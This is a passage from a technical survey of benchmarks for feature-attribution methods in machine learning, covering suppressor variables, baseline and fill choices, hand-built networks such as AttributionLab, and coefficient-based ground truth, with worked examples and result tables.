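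The opposite view is that an explanation should describe the model, and this model does use $x_2$. If someone unplugs microphone 2, the output changes from $s$ to $s+d$ and is often wrong. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the output in an example like this one. That is true of turning up the air conditioner, which changes both signals equally, but not of changing $x_2$ alone, as a faulty microphone would. An engineer looking for weak points needs to know about $x_2$, but a scientist looking for signs of singing does not.

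The proposed requirement also excludes some features that matter. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. Neither lamp alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a similar example to show that judging features one at a time is not enough. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that interacting features are outside the scope of their analysis.

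Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". They link this choice to the fill, with independent draws suited to explaining why a model refused a loan and conditional draws suited to searching for biological causes. The microphone example shows how much the fill matters. When someone is singing and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1.

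| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Shapley values or integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| The same methods, baseline (1, 2): same noise, no singing | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values with conditional draws | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of each feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Microphone 2 appears to be strong evidence against singing with a baseline of zeros, but weak evidence for singing with conditional draws. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 3 on microphone 1 alone gives an average output of 0.64, because the sound could still be loud noise without a singer. Adding the reading from microphone 2 rules this out and raises the output to 1, a gain of 0.36. The reading from microphone 2 alone leaves the average output at 0, so the gain is 0. Microphone 2's attribution is the average of these two gains, 0.18.

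The last row shows Pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues favour. It gives the suppressor a score of zero, but it describes the data as a whole, not this moment.

In the second row, the baseline produces the same zero. If the baseline contains the same noise as the input, the two differ only in the singing, which affects only $x_1$. Wilming and colleagues cite a related result for Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes scores backwards through a network. It gives the suppressor no credit if its reference point is an estimate of the noise. The dispute is therefore partly about which comparison the user wants.

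Wilming and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients makes this possibility a little harder to see, because it contains the squares of the input and the baseline, whereas a linear model gives $w_2(x_2-b_2)$. They are right that the suppressor gets a nonzero score whenever its baseline value differs from its real value.

Some benchmarks define their ground truth in a way that favours one side of the dispute. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) places tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, on three kinds of background: independent noise, correlated noise and photographs. With correlated noise, a network can use pixels beside the shape to estimate and remove the noise on top of it. The benchmark counts only the shape as correct, so an explanation loses points if it accurately shows the network using the neighbouring pixels. Faithfulness scores tend to reward highlighting such pixels, called suppressors,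 because removing them makes the model's predictions worse.

### Forcing reliance through the data

Several benchmarks try to force the model to use the planted feature by removing the alternatives. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, BAM pastes objects from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another and labels each image by both object and scene. Researchers can train a network for each task and compare their explanations of the same image. A pasted dog should matter more to the network that classifies objects than to the one that classifies scenes. This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly how either network uses the dog, but it also doesn't provide a correct score for a single explanation.

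In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) relabel the images. Suppose researchers label photographs by tossing a coin, then add a red mark to one class and a blue mark to the other. The original content no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the marks would average 50% accuracy on new photographs. If it reaches 95%, it must be using the marks, although it might use only part of each one. High accuracy is much stronger evidence that the network uses the marks here than it would be with ordinary labels.

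In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, the same rendered scene can come with questions about different objects, so a network has to find the right object to answer well. Plain gradients placed only about half of their score on the target object. The rest was not necessarily an error, because the network may also examine the other objects to rule them out.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the background can't predict the class, and that including it in an explanation is "definitely an error".

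The conclusion doesn't account for suppressors. To tell a filled circle from an empty one, a network may compare the colours inside the outline with those outside. The pixels outside don't predict the class by themselves, but they help the network interpret the pixels inside. The shapes may also stand out from their surroundings, which would help any method that favours conspicuous objects. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which attribution methods gave high scores to conspicuous image features even when those features were absent from training.

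Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes to test which faithfulness scores are reliable. They ran ten attribution methods on the four networks, measured how well each map matched the true shape, and checked which scores rose and fell with that match. The widely used Average Drop score did worst. It multiplies the image by the attribution map, which darkens areas with low attribution, and measures the drop in the network's confidence. A map that gives almost every pixel a value of 0.5 only darkens the image, yet on ordinary photographs it scored about as well as real explanations.

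The paper's own score, ARCC, did best. It combines ROAD, which fills in removed pixels using their neighbours, with a measure of stability and a penalty for highlighting large areas. The penalty probably helped on this dataset, which deliberately includes very small shapes. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, ROAD alone did about as well as ARCC. The comparison therefore supports ROAD over Average Drop, but the two scores differ in more than how they fill in removed pixels.

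For tables, Agarwal and colleagues design the data to remove features that could substitute for the intended ones. They generate well-separated clusters, and within each cluster the features are independent and only some of them affect the labels. They argue that any accurate model must then use the intended features. But Akhavan Rahnama shows a trained network whose nearest decision boundary in one cluster depends on a feature that the ground truth excludes.

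The clusters may be the reason. Even with independence within each cluster, a feature that doesn't affect the label within its cluster can still reveal which cluster an example belongs to, and so which rule applies.

### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training it. The images in AttributionLab contain patches of several colours on a uniform dark grey background, and the task is to name the patch colour with the most pixels. The weights are chosen so that the network recognises each colour and counts its pixels.

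The network is built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers, the following expression is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it is not:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ gives a detector for the number 5, which returns 1 for 5 and 0 for 4 and 6. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour. The full network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, with pixels of the named colour supporting the answer and pixels of the other patches counting against it.

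The researchers can also test the fill directly by making the network respond unpredictably to colours outside the design, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar input. To pass, a method needed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.5. Occlusion and integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours look almost the same.

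With occlusion, a network that responded only to the patch colours would give the same scores for the black and dark grey baselines, because it would ignore both colours. The difference in scores must therefore come from the simulated response to unfamiliar colours. Covering part of the background with black introduces a new colour, which changes the output, so occlusion gives the background an incorrect score.

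A baseline set to the true background also benefits from the blind spot, because every background pixel equals the baseline and so scores exactly zero, which matches the ground truth. A recording of music has no such uniform background. The closest audio equivalent would be isolated sounds separated by complete silence, where a silent baseline would do well for the same reason.

AttributionLab also shows how much unfamiliar input distorts faithfulness scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by agreement with the ground truth, then compared that ranking with those from three faithfulness scores. One of these scores, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes by the sum of those pixels' attributions.

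| Score | Rank correlation, normal network | Rank correlation, with the response to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion degraded the most, which fits the fact that it starts from an image made entirely of fill. These results are more direct than those from trained networks, because the researchers could switch the model's response to unfamiliar input on and off. Even with that response off, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the ground truth, so unfamiliar input is not their only weakness.

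The method of dividing images into segments also affected the results. LIME failed with one common segmentation program and passed with Segment Anything, a newer model. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often mislabeled evidence for the answer as evidence against it, or the reverse.

### Coefficients as ground truth

A simpler way to know what a model uses is to choose one that people can read. Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability, and treated the weights as the correct explanation. The table gives the results for HELOC, a dataset of credit applications with 23 features.

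| Method | Rank correlation with the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 |
| SHAP | 0.29 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.00 |

These results are weak evidence about which method is best. The gradient of a logistic regression is its list of weights multiplied by one common number, so the gradient's perfect score is guaranteed. SHAP measures each feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. For the linear model with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3), the Shapley values with a baseline of zeros are (2, 3). These are the correct contributions, but the benchmark would count their ranking as wrong because the first feature has the larger weight.

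Integrated gradients' score of 1.00 is odd. By definition, the method multiplies the average derivative by $x_i-b_i$, so with a baseline of zeros it should rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as "gradient multiplied by the input" does, and score 0.29. The higher score suggests that the software left out the multiplication and returned only the average derivative. If so, the table doesn't evaluate integrated gradients as most people use the term.

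LIME's score needs a similar explanation. When LIME masks features, its attributions for a linear model are $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. Versions for tables can instead add random noise to the features, and Wilming and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting attributions are roughly proportional to the model's derivatives. This version uses no fill, which would explain why its attributions are so close to the model's weights.

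Akhavan Rahnama objects that the weights can't be the ground truth for an individual prediction because they are the same for every input, and proposes using each weight times the feature's value, on the log-odds scale. This is better for individual explanations, but it amounts to a baseline of zero. In the small example, it gives (2, 3), while an equally correct explanation with a baseline of (0, 2.5) gives (2, 0.5) and fails the test. Shifting a column so that its average is zero also changes the ground truth. A fair test would state its baseline and use the same one for the explanations.

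Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows the effect of such a match. They generated tables from known distributions, which allows exact conditional draws, and used conditional Shapley values as the reference. When features were correlated at 0.5, scores from SHAP, which treats features as independent, correlated at 0.81 with the reference. SHAPR, a version designed for dependent features, reached 0.93. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values better, but this doesn't show that those values are the better explanation.

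In the same study, most methods scored lower on faithfulness as the features became more correlated, and LIME lost as much as 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Part of this decline may come from the test, which fills in a removed feature with conditional draws. When features are almost identical, these draws are close to the original value, so the output hardly changes.

### Measuring influence in trained models

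Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose a way to get ground truth about which parts of the input trained models use. They remove one part at a time and record the change in the output. They start from FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in which combinations of beaks, wings, tails and other parts define 50 species. Because the images are drawn by computer, removing a wing reveals the background behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with such images.

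The researchers extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, series of numbers that trace each bird's outline, and tables with three features. They measured the overlap between each explanation and the ground truth, where 1 means the scores are distributed identically.

| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
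| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

This approach doesn't require an accurate model. The outline classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but the researchers could still measure which parts influenced its answers, right or wrong.

For the silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP filled removed areas with zero, the same background value the ground truth uses. Their overlap with the ground truth was still low, so a matching fill is not enough for high overlap. The overlap was probably low in part because a general-purpose program had divided the silhouettes into regions that don't necessarily match wings or beaks. KernelSHAP also used only 25 masked images per explanation. The study did not vary the fills, so we can't tell from it whether another fill would have done better or worse.

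The outlines give clearer evidence about segments. KernelSHAP treated each point as a separate feature, in series of up to 1,251 points, and failed almost completely. T-SHAP, a related method that scores longer windows, reached 0.39 to 0.42 with the same kind of background data, so those data are unlikely to be the main cause of KernelSHAP's failure. Scoring every sample of an audio waveform separately would carry the same risk.

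The near-perfect score for gradients on tables comes from how the researchers defined the ground truth. They lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range and measured the change in the model's output. The slightly lower value is a baseline, although they describe the method as avoiding the need for one, and it is so close to the input that the result is almost a derivative.

The choice can reverse the ranking. The labels depend on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6, and the first and third terms of the sum are

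$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0.1. The first sine is at its peak, so lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while the same change to $x_3$ reduces it by 0.0019. By this measure, feature 3 is about 30 times as important as feature 1. Relative to a baseline of zero, however, feature 1 contributes 0.5 and feature 3 only 0.02. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zero, so it measured a different quantity from the one in the test.

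Like occlusion, removing parts one at a time misses parts that duplicate each other, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the bird. Removing pairs of parts as well would reveal them. The ground truth is an occlusion score, so occlusion with the same parts and background would match it perfectly by definition.

### From simple models to large ones

Failures on simple models are more informative than successes. Most attribution methods are supposed to work on any model of a given kind, so failing on one suitable network is enough to show that a method does not. Zhang and colleagues present AttributionLab as this kind of test and state that passing it doesn't show that a method is reliable. Akhavan Rahnama similarly argues that methods designed for complex models may explain logistic regression well but still fail on the models people need them for.

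Simple models also lack many of the difficulties that make methods differ. In a linear model, for instance, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree if they share a baseline. AttributionLab's network is nonlinear, but its response is unusually abrupt. On the line from black to a red value of 255, its red detector does nothing until 254 and then switches on completely. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so integrated gradients may behave differently on them. The researchers also chose how strongly the network responds to unfamiliar colours, so the drop in insertion's correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 can't be used as an estimate for a real classifier.

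Some findings have support from larger or more realistic models. Zhang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and different baselines again highlighted different objects. The baseline therefore matters for that network too, but without ground truth the test can't show which explanation was right. Liu and colleagues made an artificial copy of a table of wine measurements, with the same correlations between features. Explanations of models trained on the copy were close to those of models trained on the real table. This is encouraging for tables with a dozen columns, but weak evidence about recordings with thousands of interacting values.

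Measuring influence in trained models has the best chance of working at full scale, because it places no limit on the size or type of the model. It requires data whose parts researchers can remove cleanly, and a model trained on examples with such parts removed. Music with separate tracks meets the first condition. Researchers could train a large audio transformer on mixes in which each instrument is sometimes absent, then remove tracks singly and in pairs to measure their influence without an artificial fill. If the instruments played at different times, researchers could also check whether LIME identifies the right moments when the replacement is silence, noise or an average level.
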